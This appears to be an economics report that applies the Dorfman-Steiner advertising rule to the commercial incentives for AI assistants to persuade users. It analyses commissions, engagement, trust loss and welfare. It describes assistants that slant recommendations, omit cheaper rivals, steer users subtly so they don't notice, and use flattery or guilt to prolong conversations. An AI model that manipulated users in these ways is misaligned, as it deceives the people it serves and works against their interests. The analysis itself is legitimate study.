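# Can the Dorfman-Steiner advertising rule guide how much an AI assistant may influence its users?

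## The advertising rule and how AI assistants earn money

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. Suppose a user asks one for a phone charger. Several chargers would suit the user, and the maker of one pays the company that runs the assistant for every sale the assistant brings in. The assistant could simply list that charger among the others. It could also put it first, describe it more warmly, leave out a cheaper rival, or bring it up again when the user hesitates. The company has to decide how much the assistant may influence users, even if it decides only to let the assistant do whatever raises revenue.

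In 1954, Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner worked out how much a firm will spend on advertising if it wants to maximise its profit. The share of sales revenue it spends on advertising equals how strongly customers respond to advertising divided by how strongly they respond to price. Applying this rule to an assistant's persuasion is appealing because the formula is short and a company could in principle measure its inputs. Nobody appears to have published such an application, so anyone who tries it has to state the assumptions from scratch, starting with those in the original rule.

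### Demand, margin and the two elasticities

Demand is the quantity that customers buy at a given price and a given amount of advertising. The margin, *m*, is the price minus the cost of supplying one more unit. A charger that sells for $10 and costs $5 to make and ship has a margin of $5.

An elasticity measures, in percentages, how strongly demand responds to something. The price elasticity, ε_P, is the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by one per cent, written as a positive number. If it is 2, a one per cent price rise cuts sales by two per cent. The advertising elasticity, ε_A, is the percentage rise in sales when advertising rises by one per cent. If it is 0.1, the firm needs about ten per cent more advertising to sell one per cent more.

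Consumer surplus is the most each buyer would have paid minus the price, added up over all buyers. Somebody who would have paid $14 for the $10 charger gains $4. The derivation below does not include consumer surplus, and this omission becomes important later.

### Deriving the rule

Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, a long survey of the field, sets out the model as follows. A firm chooses a price *P* and an amount of advertising *A*, which might be a number of fliers or minutes of television time. Each unit of advertising costs κ, so the firm spends κA. Customers buy Q(P,A) units, which cost C(Q) to produce. Hence:

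Profit = P·Q(P,A) − C(Q) − κA

At the most profitable combination of price and advertising, a tiny change in either one leaves profit unchanged. Otherwise, the firm could earn more by making that change or the opposite one.

Take the price first. A small increase earns the firm a little more on each of the Q units it sells. It also drives some customers away, and each lost sale costs the firm its margin, P − C′, where C′ is the cost of one more unit. Gain and loss balance when

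Q + (P − C′)·∂Q/∂P = 0

The term ∂Q/∂P, the change in sales per unit change in price, is negative. The price elasticity is −(P/Q)·∂Q/∂P, and putting that into the equation gives the markup rule:

(P − C′)/P = 1/ε_P

So the margin, as a fraction of the price, is one divided by the price elasticity. Customers who hardly react to price therefore pay a large markup.

Now advertising. One more unit costs κ and brings in ∂Q/∂A extra sales, each worth the margin. The firm stops adding units when

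(P − C′)·∂Q/∂A = κ

Multiply both sides by A/PQ. The right-hand side becomes κA/PQ, which is advertising spending as a share of sales revenue, or advertising intensity. Since the advertising elasticity is (A/Q)·∂Q/∂A, the equation turns into

κA/PQ = ((P − C′)/P)·ε_A

The markup rule lets us replace the margin term with 1/ε_P, and the result is the Dorfman-Steiner rule:

κA/PQ = ε_A/ε_P

The version of the formula that includes the margin holds even when the firm can't set its price. Price elasticity enters the final version only because a firm that is free to set its price will choose a markup that reflects it. This also explains why firms advertise more heavily when customers are less sensitive to price, as Mañez points out in *Advertising*, a set of university lecture notes. The firm earns a larger margin on such customers, so each extra sale justifies more advertising.

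For the charger, the price is $10, the unit cost is $5 and ε_P is 2. The margin is half the price, as the markup rule requires, so $10 is the right price for this firm. With ε_A at 0.1, advertising intensity is 0.1/2, or 5%. On sales of $100 million (ten million chargers), the firm spends $5 million on advertising.

We can check that this is the stopping point by raising the budget by one per cent, or $50,000. Sales then rise by 0.1%, or 10,000 chargers, which at $5 each earn $50,000, just enough to cover the extra advertising. The last dollar of advertising therefore brings in $2 of sales, of which $1 goes on making chargers and $1 pays for the advertising. Bagwell shows more generally that, at the optimum, the revenue from one more dollar of advertising equals the price elasticity.

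The example has another feature that the formula hides. Suppose both elasticities stay the same at every level of spending. Then profit, before any fixed costs, looks like this:

| Advertising | Chargers sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million | 9.33 million | $44.2 million |
| $5 million | 10 million | $45.0 million |
| $10 million | 10.72 million | $43.6 million |

Halving the advertising budget lowers the firm's profit by about 2%, and doubling it lowers profit by about 3%. Customers would notice the difference between half as much advertising and twice as much, but the firm might struggle to detect the difference in its profit.

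### What the rule assumes

The model has one firm in it. It faces no rival who might respond, and it sets price and advertising together. Mañez works out what happens with several identical firms whose market shares match their shares of total advertising. If there are N of them, and the elasticities now describe the whole market, each firm's advertising intensity becomes

(N − 1 + ε_A)/(N²·ε_P)

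With one firm and the charger's elasticities, this again gives 5%. With two firms it gives 13.75%, with five 8.2%, and with ten about 4.6%. The figure jumps from one firm to two because of business-stealing: each firm now advertises to take its competitor's customers as well as to find new ones, and much of the spending cancels out. The figure then falls as more firms enter, because margins get thinner and a stolen customer is worth less.

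This may partly explain why the simple ratio predicts advertising spending well in some markets and poorly in others. Mañez reproduces figures comparing the ratio of the elasticities with actual spending in eight Australian consumer markets. The two nearly match for fuel (1.7% of revenue predicted, 1.6% spent), soap and instant coffee. But toothpaste makers spent 5.9% where the ratio gave 2.4%, and tobacco firms spent 4.6% where it gave 1.9%. Rivalry would push spending above the ratio, though the figures alone can't establish that it did.

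Other market structures change the optimal amount of advertising in other ways. *Optimal Generic Advertising under Bilateral Imperfect Competition between Processors and Retailers* (Chung, Eom and colleagues, 2013) studied the advertising that American beef producers pay for jointly through a levy. Accounting for the market power of the processors and retailers between farmer and shopper lowered the optimal amount, while accounting for imports raised it. The one-firm formula will therefore probably be off when applied to a chain of several companies, and an assistant that recommends other companies' products is part of such a chain.

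The firm also has to know its elasticities to set its advertising budget, and advertising can change them. Bagwell gives an example in which advertising raises what each customer is willing to pay. If the charger's price is $10 and customers' willingness to pay is spread evenly between zero and $15, the price elasticity is 2. If advertising then raises every customer's willingness to pay by a third, so that the highest is $20, the elasticity at $10 falls to 1, and a firm with a unit cost of $5 would want to raise its price to $12.50. The rule still holds at the optimum, but if the best budget is far from today's, the firm can't find it just by measuring today's elasticities.

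Finally, the rule applies only if there is an interior optimum, meaning a finite, nonzero amount of advertising at which one more unit stops adding to profit. This is likely for ordinary advertising, because airtime costs money and the most responsive buyers come in first. It is less likely for an assistant, where one more persuasive sentence costs almost nothing. The basic model also covers a single period, so it leaves out the goodwill that advertising can build or use up over the years. Economists have derived related rules that include it.

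### A rule about profit

The Dorfman-Steiner model does not show how much advertising would be good for the people who see it. It assumes that consumers respond to advertising without explaining why, so Bagwell considers it "not yet suitable for normative analysis", that is, for judging whether the outcome is good.

The charger's advertising elasticity of 0.1 might come entirely from people who needed a charger and hadn't heard of this one. They buy it and are glad they did, so the advertising has helped them. Or it might come from people who thought the charger was worth $8 until an advertisement persuaded them it was worth $12, and who then bought it for $10. Each of them is $2 better off by their valuation after the advertisement, but $2 worse off by their valuation before it. The firm's sales, elasticities and best budget can be identical in both cases.

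Economists have argued for about a century over how advertising typically works. On the persuasive view, it changes tastes, creates brand loyalty and lets firms charge more. On the informative view, which became prominent in the 1960s, it tells people what products exist and at what price, which increases competition. On the complementary view, customers enjoy the advertising alongside the product, as when a watch brings its owner more prestige because it is well advertised. Bagwell concludes from decades of studies that no single view fits every market.

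Some evidence suggests that advertising can benefit buyers. In the 1960s some American states banned all advertising of eyeglasses and others allowed it, and the economist Lee Benham found substantially higher prices where the ban applied. So we can't assume that less persuasion always leaves buyers better off. But the rule still doesn't show how much advertising is good for them. If a firm spends 5% of its revenue on advertising, the ratio of elasticities is the same whether that is far too much for its customers' good or too little.

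### How assistants earn money

Whether an assistant's operator has a reason to influence users depends on who pays the operator and for what. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, usage fees from developers who build on its models, and advertising, which supports a free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI says more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article on the launch of the advertisements, adds e-commerce to the list. The obvious way to earn from shopping is a commission, a share of the price when a user buys through the assistant. A 10% commission on the $10 charger would give the operator a margin of $1 per sale.

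Each of these sources gives the operator a different incentive. A subscriber pays the same each month whichever charger they buy, so the operator gains nothing from steering them towards one. It does gain if they keep subscribing, so it has an interest in engagement, meaning how much and how often people use the service. With a commission, the operator earns money when a user makes a particular purchase. Advertising encourages it to seek both engagement and purchases, because more conversations mean more places to show advertisements, and a click or a sale can bring in additional money. According to OpenAI, most campaigns on ChatGPT now use either bidding per click or bidding aimed at outcomes such as purchases.

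In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would start showing advertisements at the bottom of ChatGPT's answers to American users of the free version and of Go, an $8-a-month subscription (Fortune, 2026). It began testing them with a small number of users in February. OpenAI says the advertisements are separate from the answers and don't influence them. The assistant in the charger example slants the answer itself, which OpenAI has not said it does.

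OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* gives annualised revenue of $100 million in March, and OpenAI announced on 31 August that it had reached $1 billion. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers were using the platform, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) quotes Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, as putting annualised revenue at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November.

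An annualised figure, or run rate, scales a recent stretch of revenue up to twelve months. Including one of the busiest shopping days of the year inflates the run rate of any business that sells advertising, so $2 billion is probably the better guide to the ordinary pace. SiliconANGLE reported in August that OpenAI was aiming for $2.5 billion in advertising revenue by the end of 2026. OpenAI has already passed that goal if it means a run rate, but the goal is out of reach if it means revenue for the calendar year, because the business was still running at $1 billion a year at the end of August.

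For now, OpenAI earns far more from people and businesses who pay it directly than from advertising. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put total annualised revenue at $50 billion in October, and Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* relays a Wall Street Journal report that it had barely moved by the end of November. Advertising was therefore about 4% of the total at its pre-holiday pace and 6% at its Cyber Monday pace. But advertising revenue was growing fast over those two months while the total was flat, which gives OpenAI an obvious reason to rely more on advertising.

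The $3 billion is what advertisers pay OpenAI, so that 4% or 6% is not an advertising intensity like the charger firm's 5%. In the rule's terms, the money is part of the advertisers' κA. It comes from more than 100,000 firms, each of which can weigh ChatGPT against television or search advertising as Dorfman and Steiner described. OpenAI reports that one online shop took in three dollars of sales for each dollar it spent on ChatGPT advertisements over 28 days. If the shop's price elasticity were 2 and its next advertising dollar did as well as its average one, the shop should spend more under the rule. But its last dollar may have brought in much less than the average, and some of those customers might have bought anyway.

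The same $3 billion is income for OpenAI. These figures don't include the separate cost to the company of having ChatGPT itself promote a product more strongly.

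## What the rule says when an assistant does the persuading

Before we can apply the Dorfman-Steiner rule to an assistant, we need to redefine each of its symbols. A charger company that buys more television advertising knows what it bought and what it paid. If the company's assistant describes the charger more warmly, that also promotes the charger, but the company gets no invoice and has no obvious way to measure the added promotion. The definitions proposed below, and the formulas for lost trust and for engagement that follow from them, are original to this report.

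The closest published work is probably Dai and Koh's *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (2024). They model a seller who can raise each buyer's willingness to pay at a cost, and name conversations with language models as one way to do this. They treat the Dorfman-Steiner rule as the special case in which every buyer gets the same amount of persuasion.

### What the symbols stand for

Persuasive effort, *A*, is how much an assistant does to move a user towards an option or towards further use. Besides the warmer wording, reminders and omissions in the charger example, it might include an appeal to the user's fear of a flat battery. These have no common unit. Tokens, the fragments of words that language models produce and that developers pay for, measure only length, so leaving out a rival product would lower the token count even though it adds to *A*.

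A researcher could ask people to rate conversations for pushiness instead. But an elasticity is the response to a one per cent increase, and it's hard to say what one per cent more pushiness would be on a ten-point scale. We also can't define a unit of effort as whatever raises sales by a certain amount, because that would fix the elasticity by definition. The examples below treat *A* as a count of promotional moves, such as a sentence in the charger's favour or a reminder, which is crude but measurable.

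A single number also doesn't show how the effort is divided among users, so two assistants with the same average *A* could have quite different effects. In an example from Dai and Koh, buyers' valuations of a product are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a seller with no advertising charges 0.5. If the seller must raise every buyer's valuation by the same amount, as in the Dorfman-Steiner case, the best price is about 0.57. If the seller can choose how much to persuade each buyer, the best price is about 0.82, because the seller can charge a high price and then persuade only the buyers who would otherwise not buy. An assistant talks to users one at a time, so it is much closer to the second seller than a television advertisement is.

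The quantity sold, *Q*, counts whatever earns the operator money: chargers if it takes a commission, clicks if advertisers pay per click, and minutes if it shows advertisements throughout a conversation. The charger's maker usually sets its price, not the operator. In ChatGPT's current advertising system, an auction tool determines where an advertisement goes and what the advertiser pays, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

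In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let users who click on an ad talk to an agent sponsored by a business. A shop that controlled both its prices and its agent's sales pitch would be an exception. It would be in nearly the position Dorfman and Steiner described, so their original ratio of elasticities would suit it well enough.

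### The margin form

An operator on commission earns $1 on each $10 charger however sensitive buyers are to price. Since it sets no markup of its own, the ratio of elasticities drops out, and the operator needs the version of the rule that contains the margin:

κA/PQ = (m/P)·ε_A

Suppose the advertising elasticity is 0.1. A maker that ran its own assistant and kept the full $5 margin would spend 5% of sales revenue on persuasion, as before. The operator, earning a $1 commission, would spend 1%. Using the charger's two elasticities in the original ratio would therefore overstate the operator's spending fivefold.

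The size of the commission therefore affects how hard the assistant pushes. At a commission of 30%, the operator would spend 3% of sales revenue on persuasion. A retailer that sells its own goods through an assistant has more reason to persuade than an independent operator with a small commission, even if their users are identical.

Many assistants are free to use, and then *P* may not exist at all. Multiplying both sides by PQ gets rid of it:

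κA = ε_A·mQ

The best amount to spend on persuasion is the advertising elasticity times gross profit, which is the margin times the number of sales. Wright (2008) proposed this formula in *A new theorem for optimizing the advertising budget*. Wright averaged earlier studies to get an advertising elasticity of 0.11, and so advised companies with no other information to spend 11% of their gross profit on advertising. The journal version, Wright (2009), describes the theorem as a replacement for Dorfman-Steiner.

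Calling Wright's formula "new" overstates its originality. It rearranges the Dorfman-Steiner condition for advertising and leaves out the condition for price. Bagwell notes that Rasmussen had analysed optimal advertising at a fixed price in 1952, two years before Dorfman and Steiner, and Bochman (2021), in *Advertising Models*, gives the margin version as the Dorfman-Steiner theorem. Still, Wright's version is more convenient for assistants, since an operator knows its gross profit but may not know the price elasticity of demand for chargers.

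Gross profit depends on how much the firm already advertises, so 11% of today's gross profit is the right budget only if the firm is already close to its optimum. The 0.11 figure also dates from 2008, so it is not evidence of how people respond to a persuasive assistant.

The margin can also change a lot. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, reports that one advertiser paid $1.72 for a click on a ChatGPT advertisement, and estimates that the click would be worth only about $0.26 at the rate of return on Google's advertisements. Suppose an operator earned $1.72 a click and advertisers then bid the price down to $0.26. With a constant elasticity of 0.1, the most profitable amount of effort to win clicks would fall by 88%, even though nothing about the users had changed. The margin can also rise as assistants improve. *Monetizing Intelligence*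 (2026), which models a platform with both advertising and subscriptions, points out that a more capable assistant better understands what a user is looking for, so it can match advertisements to users better. It may therefore earn more from each advertisement.

### When persuasion gets cheaper

The rule gives an amount to spend. Spending is a fair guide to the amount of advertising on television, because the price of airtime doesn't change much from one month to the next, but it is a bad guide to the amount of persuasion by an assistant.

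Take the maker that runs its own assistant and earns $5 a charger, and suppose sales follow

Q = Q₀·A^0.1

where Q₀ is a constant. The elasticity is then 0.1 at every level of effort. The maker adds effort until the next unit earns just what it costs, mQ′(A) = κ, where Q′(A) is the extra sales from one more unit. Solving for *A* gives

A = (0.1·m·Q₀/κ)^(1/0.9)

If the unit cost κ falls to a hundredth of its earlier level, effort rises by a factor of 100^(1/0.9), or about 167, and sales rise by a factor of 167^0.1, or about 1.67. The maker, which used to sell $100 million of chargers and spend $5 million on persuasion, now sells $167 million and spends $8.3 million, which is still 5%. An auditor who looked only at the spending share would see no change, even though the assistant was making a hundred times as many promotional moves for each charger sold.

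A hundredfold fall in cost is plausible if the comparison is with human sales staff or paid media. At a price of $10 per million tokens, an extra fifty-token sentence costs a twentieth of a cent. Rewording a sentence the assistant was going to write anyway costs nothing.

That example fails as κ approaches zero, though, because the formula then gives unlimited effort and sales, while only so many people need a charger. In practice the response must saturate. Bagwell describes a model by Butters in which each advertisement reaches one consumer at random, so a growing share of the advertisements reach people who have already seen one. Bochman describes a model by Vidale and Wolfe in which advertising works only on the part of the market that the firm hasn't yet won.

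We can adapt the first of these to the operator with the $1 commission. Suppose 20% of users would pick the sponsored charger with no persuasion, and persuasion can win over at most another 40%. With *a* units of effort per user, the share who buy it is

0.2 + 0.4·(1 − e^(−a))

The operator stops when the commission from one more unit, 0.4·e^(−a) dollars, has fallen to κ. This gives:

| Cost of one unit of effort | Units per user | Users who buy | Spending as a share of sales revenue |
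|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 0.7 | 40% | 3.5% |
| 0.2 cents | 5.3 | 59.8% | 0.18% |
| 0.002 cents | 9.9 | 60.0% | 0.003% |

By the last row, the operator spends almost nothing and has persuaded nearly everyone who could be persuaded. So, depending on the shape of the response, the spending share can stay the same while influence grows, or fall sharply while influence reaches its maximum. In either case, a cap on the spending share would do very little to limit persuasion.

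An assistant can have a large influence on its users even when the measured elasticity is low. The elasticity is 0.35 in the first row of the table and about 0.02 in the second, but the second assistant has tripled the share of users who buy the charger. Users hardly respond to more effort because the assistant has already persuaded nearly everyone it can. A researcher who varied that effort slightly would see only the weak response, and might wrongly conclude that the assistant has little influence.

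So far κ has been the cost of persuasion within a conversation. Making a model persuasive may also take a separate round of training, which the firm pays for once. This one-time cost affects whether the firm should train the model that way, but not how hard the assistant should push in each conversation afterward.

A big operator could easily recover the cost of training for persuasion. If a company with a billion users, roughly as many as ChatGPT has, spent $10 million on this training, it would cost a cent per user. At a $1 commission, the company would recover that once one user in a hundred had bought one extra charger. It could also apply the advertising rule to the training budget, adding training until the last dollar spent brings in a dollar of gross profit. But it would have trouble deciding which spending to count, because training that makes a model better at explaining things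 or noticing what a user cares about probably also makes it better at selling, and the company would have paid for most of that training anyway.

### Lost trust as a cost

If computing costs don't hold persuasion back, the remaining brake within the profit calculation is what the operator stands to lose later. A user who feels pushed may ignore the assistant's next recommendation, cancel a subscription or move to a rival. Call the future revenue that the operator loses this way L(A). Profit is then mQ(A) − κA − L(A), and the operator stops adding effort when

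mQ′(A) = κ + L′(A)

L′(A) is the future revenue lost from one more unit of effort. In the middle row of the table, a unit costs 0.2 cents and 59.8% of users buy. If each unit also reduces the operator's future revenue by 5 cents, the most profitable effort falls from 5.3 units to 2.0, and 55% of users buy. If the loss is about 40 cents, even the first unit is unprofitable, and a purely profit-seeking operator would leave its users alone. The amount of persuasion now depends almost entirely on L′(A), and computing costs hardly matter.

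A figure like 5 cents is roughly the chance that one more unit of effort drives a user away, multiplied by what that user would have been worth. If the user is worth $30 and the chance is one in 600, the product is 5 cents. If the chance is one in 6,000, the product is half a cent, and the operator goes back up to 4 units of effort, at which 59% of users buy.

The operator's calculation includes a user's loss only to the extent that the user reacts to it, so undetected steering is a serious problem for the formula. Someone who doesn't notice that the assistant favoured a charger has no reason to trust it less. They might still be disappointed if the charger breaks, but if it works and merely cost $2 more than an equally good rival, they may never find out that they overpaid.

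An operator can also consider lost trust when choosing how its assistant persuades. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose among five books. They picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when it was only placed in search results, 61.1% when an assistant tried to persuade them, and 40.7% when the assistant did so subtly. With a $1 commission, the subtle version would earn the operator about 20 cents less per user than the stronger one, but it would be more profitable if it saved more than 20 cents per user in lost trust. Adding L(A) to the formula can therefore lead the operator to persuade less or to persuade in ways that are harder to spot.

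*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published equivalent to this trust-loss term. In its model, an assistant answers each query with or without an advertisement. Users who have seen many advertisements are less likely to return, while those who have had many answers without them are more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. The most profitable policy is to show an advertisement only if it earns more now than leaving it out is worth in the long run. Both kinds of answer cost the same to compute, so the computing cost cancels out of the comparison of immediate profits, much as κ nearly vanishes above.

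In the simulated markets, heavy advertising earned more at first but shrank the user base and slowed subscription growth. Switching later to answers without advertisements didn't fully reverse these losses. Competition strengthened the case for advertising less, since users could leave for a rival.

In the model, however, seeing advertisements also makes users more willing to subscribe, presumably to get away from them. OpenAI lets users avoid advertisements by upgrading to a plan without them or by accepting fewer messages a day on the free version. The operator then gains subscription revenue from some of the users who are annoyed, which makes L′(A) smaller. Zhang and colleagues model a reaction to advertisements that the assistant displays, so their results would carry over to a slanted recommendation only if users could tell that it was slanted.

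There is little evidence on the size of L′(A). In March 2026, about six weeks after it started testing advertisements in the United States, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that users seldom dismissed the advertisements (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). If that is right, L′(A) was close to zero for those advertisements at that volume, and a profit-maximising firm would show more of them. OpenAI did expand the test to other countries. But six weeks is a short time for trust to erode, OpenAI chose the metrics, and the advertisements were labelled and kept separate from the answers. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites a Zappi survey in which some users said advertising would make them less willing to use personalisation. That reluctance would leave the assistant with less information about its users, but might not show up in a trust score.

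### Trust as a stock

L(A) squeezes everything that happens later into one number. Economists have a more careful way to handle effects that last. In 1962, Marc Nerlove and Kenneth Arrow treated advertising as an investment that builds up a stock of goodwill, *G*, which then wears off. Grabowski (1977), in *The Effects of Advertising on Intraindustry Shifts in Demand*, sets out their model. If a fraction λ of the stock disappears each year, the yearly change in goodwill is A − λG. Customers respond to the stock rather than to this year's advertising, and ε_G is the percentage rise in sales when the stock rises by one per cent. With a discount rate *r*, which is the yearly return the firm could get elsewhere, the best stock satisfies

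κG/PQ = (m/P)·ε_G/(r + λ)

In a steady state the firm advertises just enough to replace what wears off, so that A = λG. The advertising share is then

κA/PQ = (m/P)·ε_G·λ/(r + λ)

Suppose the charger maker's margin is half its price, ε_G is 0.1, goodwill wears off at 40% a year and the discount rate is 10%. The best stock of goodwill would cost 10% of a year's sales to build, and the maker would spend 4% of sales each year to maintain it. With a discount rate of zero, it would spend 5%, the same share that the ordinary margin form of the rule gives. The share is slightly lower at a 10% discount rate because some of the benefit of advertising comes later.

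The model has had some success with ordinary advertising. Grabowski estimated it for five American industries in the 1960s and found that the calculated optimum was close to actual spending for cigarettes, soft drinks and cereals.

For an assistant, it's natural to read the stock as trust. Nerlove and Arrow's firm builds goodwill by advertising, but an assistant builds trust by being useful and uses it up by pushing products. Grosset and Viscolani's *Dynamic advertising with constant exogenous interference* is a partial precedent. In its model, goodwill is continually reduced by something outside the firm, whereas an assistant's trust is reduced by its own operator. The firm's goodwill can fall below zero, and at that point nobody buys.

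Say good answers add *b* units of trust a year, each unit of persuasive effort destroys *s* units, and trust otherwise wears off at the rate λ. The yearly change in trust is b − λG − sA. If one more unit of trust brings in *v* dollars of revenue a year, then in a steady state

L′(A) = s·v/(r + λ)

Here λ is also the rate at which trust lost through persuasion recovers, as users forget. With λ at 40% and *r* at 10%, destroying trust that brings in $1 a year costs the operator $2 in total. If users forget more slowly, at 10% a year, it costs $5, so the operator has much more reason to be careful.

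The discount rate matters in the same way. A company that badly needs cash, or expects a rival to overtake it soon, might discount the future at 60% a year. With λ back at 40%, the same loss of trust then costs it only $1, so it pushes harder than a patient company with the same assistant and users would. Steering that users don't notice makes *s* small, and no discount rate, however low, compensates for that.

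Trust may fall suddenly, whereas this formula assumes that it falls smoothly. A newspaper might reveal that an assistant has been slanting its recommendations for a year, and users who had noticed nothing would all react at once. An operator that had estimated L′(A) from small experiments would have missed most of the loss. A cautious operator would add an allowance for exposure, but it would have to guess how likely exposure is.

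### When the operator sells time

The same reasoning applies to engagement. Suppose the operator earns a fixed amount *m* for each minute of use, after paying for the computing, and users spend T(A) minutes with the assistant. Persuasive effort now means whatever keeps them there or brings them back: a question at the end of an answer, a reminder the next morning, some flattery, a hint of disappointment when the user says goodbye. The operator stops adding effort when

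mT′(A) = κ + L′(A)

Say the assistant's advertisements earn 1 cent a minute and computing costs 0.4 cents, so the margin is 0.6 cents. The assistant ends its answer about chargers by offering to compare cables too, which costs 0.1 cents to generate and keeps the average user for two more minutes. Those two minutes earn 1.2 cents, so the offer is worth making unless it loses the operator more than 1.1 cents of future revenue. The formula does not distinguish users who are glad of the comparison from users who wasted two minutes on it.

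When a subscriber pays a flat fee, each extra minute adds computing costs but no revenue, so *m* is negative and the operator would prefer a shorter conversation. The operator wants the subscriber to renew. If one more unit of effort raises the chance of renewing a $20 subscription by one percentage point, it earns 20 cents on average, which the operator has to weigh against κ, L′(A) and the cost of any extra use.

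When OpenAI announced its advertisements, it included the principle "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" (quoted in Reece 2026). This amounts to a promise not to choose *A* by this condition, even on the plans where advertising gives OpenAI a positive *m*. Reece, a software developer, doubts that such restraint is easy to maintain once a company makes money from advertisements. The principle mentions only time, while engagement also includes messages and return visits.

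L′(A) can even be negative for engagement. Someone who talks to an assistant every evening may form a habit, and then today's effort raises future revenue, as advertising does in Nerlove and Arrow's original model. Suppose the offer to compare cables adds 0.5 cents of future revenue through habit and loses none through annoyance. The offer still costs 0.1 cents, so the operator would profit from making it even if it shortened today's conversation by half a minute.

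## The case for letting profit and user exit set the level

Some economists would let the operator choose its own level of persuasive effort. They argue that a seller's persuasion is often a service to the buyer, that a firm will provide too little of this service if it can't collect the full value, and that badly served customers will go elsewhere. They conclude that nobody outside the firm needs to decide how much an assistant may influence its users. Most of the theory behind this position is about ordinary advertising and dates from the 1960s to the 1990s, but two newer models of AI markets support the claim that badly served customers will leave.

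### How advertising can help buyers

On the informative view, a buyer who responds to an advertisement has usually learned something, such as a price. In the 1970s Phillip Nelson argued that this holds even for advertisements that contain no facts, at least for products that people can judge only by using them. As Bagwell explains the argument, an extra customer is worth most to a firm with low costs and a good product, because the firm earns more on each sale and more of its customers come back. Such a firm therefore advertises most, and buyers who pick the advertised brand tend to get a good deal, even if they never think about why.

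Nelson's argument is weaker when sellers bid for an assistant's recommendation. Suppose two chargers each sell for $10. One costs $5 to make, and the other costs $3 but breaks within a year. The maker of the worse charger can pay up to $7 for a sale, while its rival can pay only $5. Schmalensee made the general objection in 1978 that if poor products are cheaper to make, their sellers may gain more from extra demand. Repeat business helps the better charger only if buyers remember which brand broke. Bagwell finds no strong evidence that heavily advertised products are generally better, though a link is more likely where the advertising gives direct information.

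On the complementary view, advertising can make a product more valuable to a buyer without informing them. Gary Becker complained that economists had taken consumers' tastes to be "either too stable or too easily manipulated" (quoted in Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*). In *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, Becker and Murphy (1993) keep tastes fixed and treat an advertisement and its product as complements, so having more of one makes the other more valuable. In an earlier version by George Stigler and Becker, a buyer enjoys Z = g(A)·X, where X is the number of units and g(A) rises with advertising. If advertising raises g from 1 to 1.1, ten units are as good as eleven used to be.

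In Becker and Murphy's version, people may like or dislike the advertisement itself. If they dislike it, somebody has to compensate them for seeing it, as television companies do with free programmes. Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, accepts this test but concludes from it that most advertising is a bad, since few people would pay to see it. Quiggin also notes that an advertisement can complement a product by making people discontented with what they already own. For example, a new phone may be a bigger improvement on the old one only because the advertisement made the owner like the old one less.

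We can apply the same test to ChatGPT's labelled advertisements. A user who accepts fewer free messages to remove the ads is giving up something to avoid them, and one who keeps the ads presumably finds the extra messages worth it. But a slanted recommendation is part of the answer, and users aren't offered the answer without it, so they can't show how much they would give up to avoid it.

### Why a monopolist may advertise too little

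Let *W* be total welfare, meaning the firm's profit plus consumer surplus (the area under the demand curve above the price):

W(P,A) = Profit(P,A) + ∫ Q(p,A) dp, with p running from P up to R

Here *R* is the price at which nobody buys. Start from the firm's most profitable combination of price and advertising, and suppose that it advertises slightly more and adjusts its price to suit. Profit hardly changes, because the firm was already at its best point. Buyers are affected in two ways. If the price rises by P′(A) for each extra unit of advertising, they pay that much more on each of the Q units they buy. But demand is also higher, by ∂Q/∂A, at every price above *P*, which adds to consumer surplus. Hence:

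dW/dA = −Q·P′(A) + ∫ ∂Q/∂A dp, again from P up to R

If the advertising doesn't raise the price, the first term can't be negative. The second term is positive, so welfare would rise if the firm advertised more than it wants to. The firm stops too early because it charges everyone the same price, so it can't collect the extra value to buyers who would have paid more.

Suppose advertising only tells more people that the charger exists, and that these people value it just as current buyers do. The best price then stays at $10. With a price elasticity of 2 at every price, consumer surplus equals sales revenue, which is $100 million, or $10 a charger on average. If the firm adds one per cent, or $50,000, to its $5 million advertising budget, it just breaks even on the increase, as before, but buyers gain $100,000. If we count buyers' gains along with profit, the best budget is about $17 million,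 more than three times what the firm chooses. Spending that much would cut its profit from $45 million to about $39.5 million.

Bagwell credits this result to several papers, including Shapiro (1980) on informative advertising, and Nichols (1985) and Becker and Murphy on complementary advertising. Shapiro's paper, *Advertising and Welfare*, replied to an article of the same name by Dixit and Norman (1978), who had argued that a monopolist's advertising is excessive if it raises the price. Shapiro objected that their calculation assumes the people who bought the product before the advertising are the ones who would value it most afterward.

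An example with two people illustrates the objection. Suppose a charger sells for $10. One person values it at $11 and has heard of it, while the other would value it at $14 but hasn't heard of it, so only the first buys. Advertising then reaches the second person, who buys one and gains $4. Anyone who assumes that the person with the $14 valuation bought first would attribute the added sale to the $11 buyer and count a gain of only $1.

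By this way of counting, advertising can leave buyers better off even if it raises the price. In Nichols's model, they gain if advertising raises the value of the product by a larger percentage than it raises the price. In the first section's example of higher willingness to pay, advertising raised everyone's valuation by a third and the firm's best price by a quarter, from $10 to $12.50. Consumer surplus per potential customer rose from 83 cents to $1.41, measured by the new valuations.

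Becker and Murphy are more cautious than some of their allies. They say that whether there is too much or too little advertising depends on several variables, including whether the firm has to charge everyone the same price. Bagwell notes that a firm able to target its advertising and charge each group a different price may capture the gain, which would give it more reason to advertise the right amount. A shop that controls both its prices and its sales agent might be able to do this, but an operator on a fixed commission can't.

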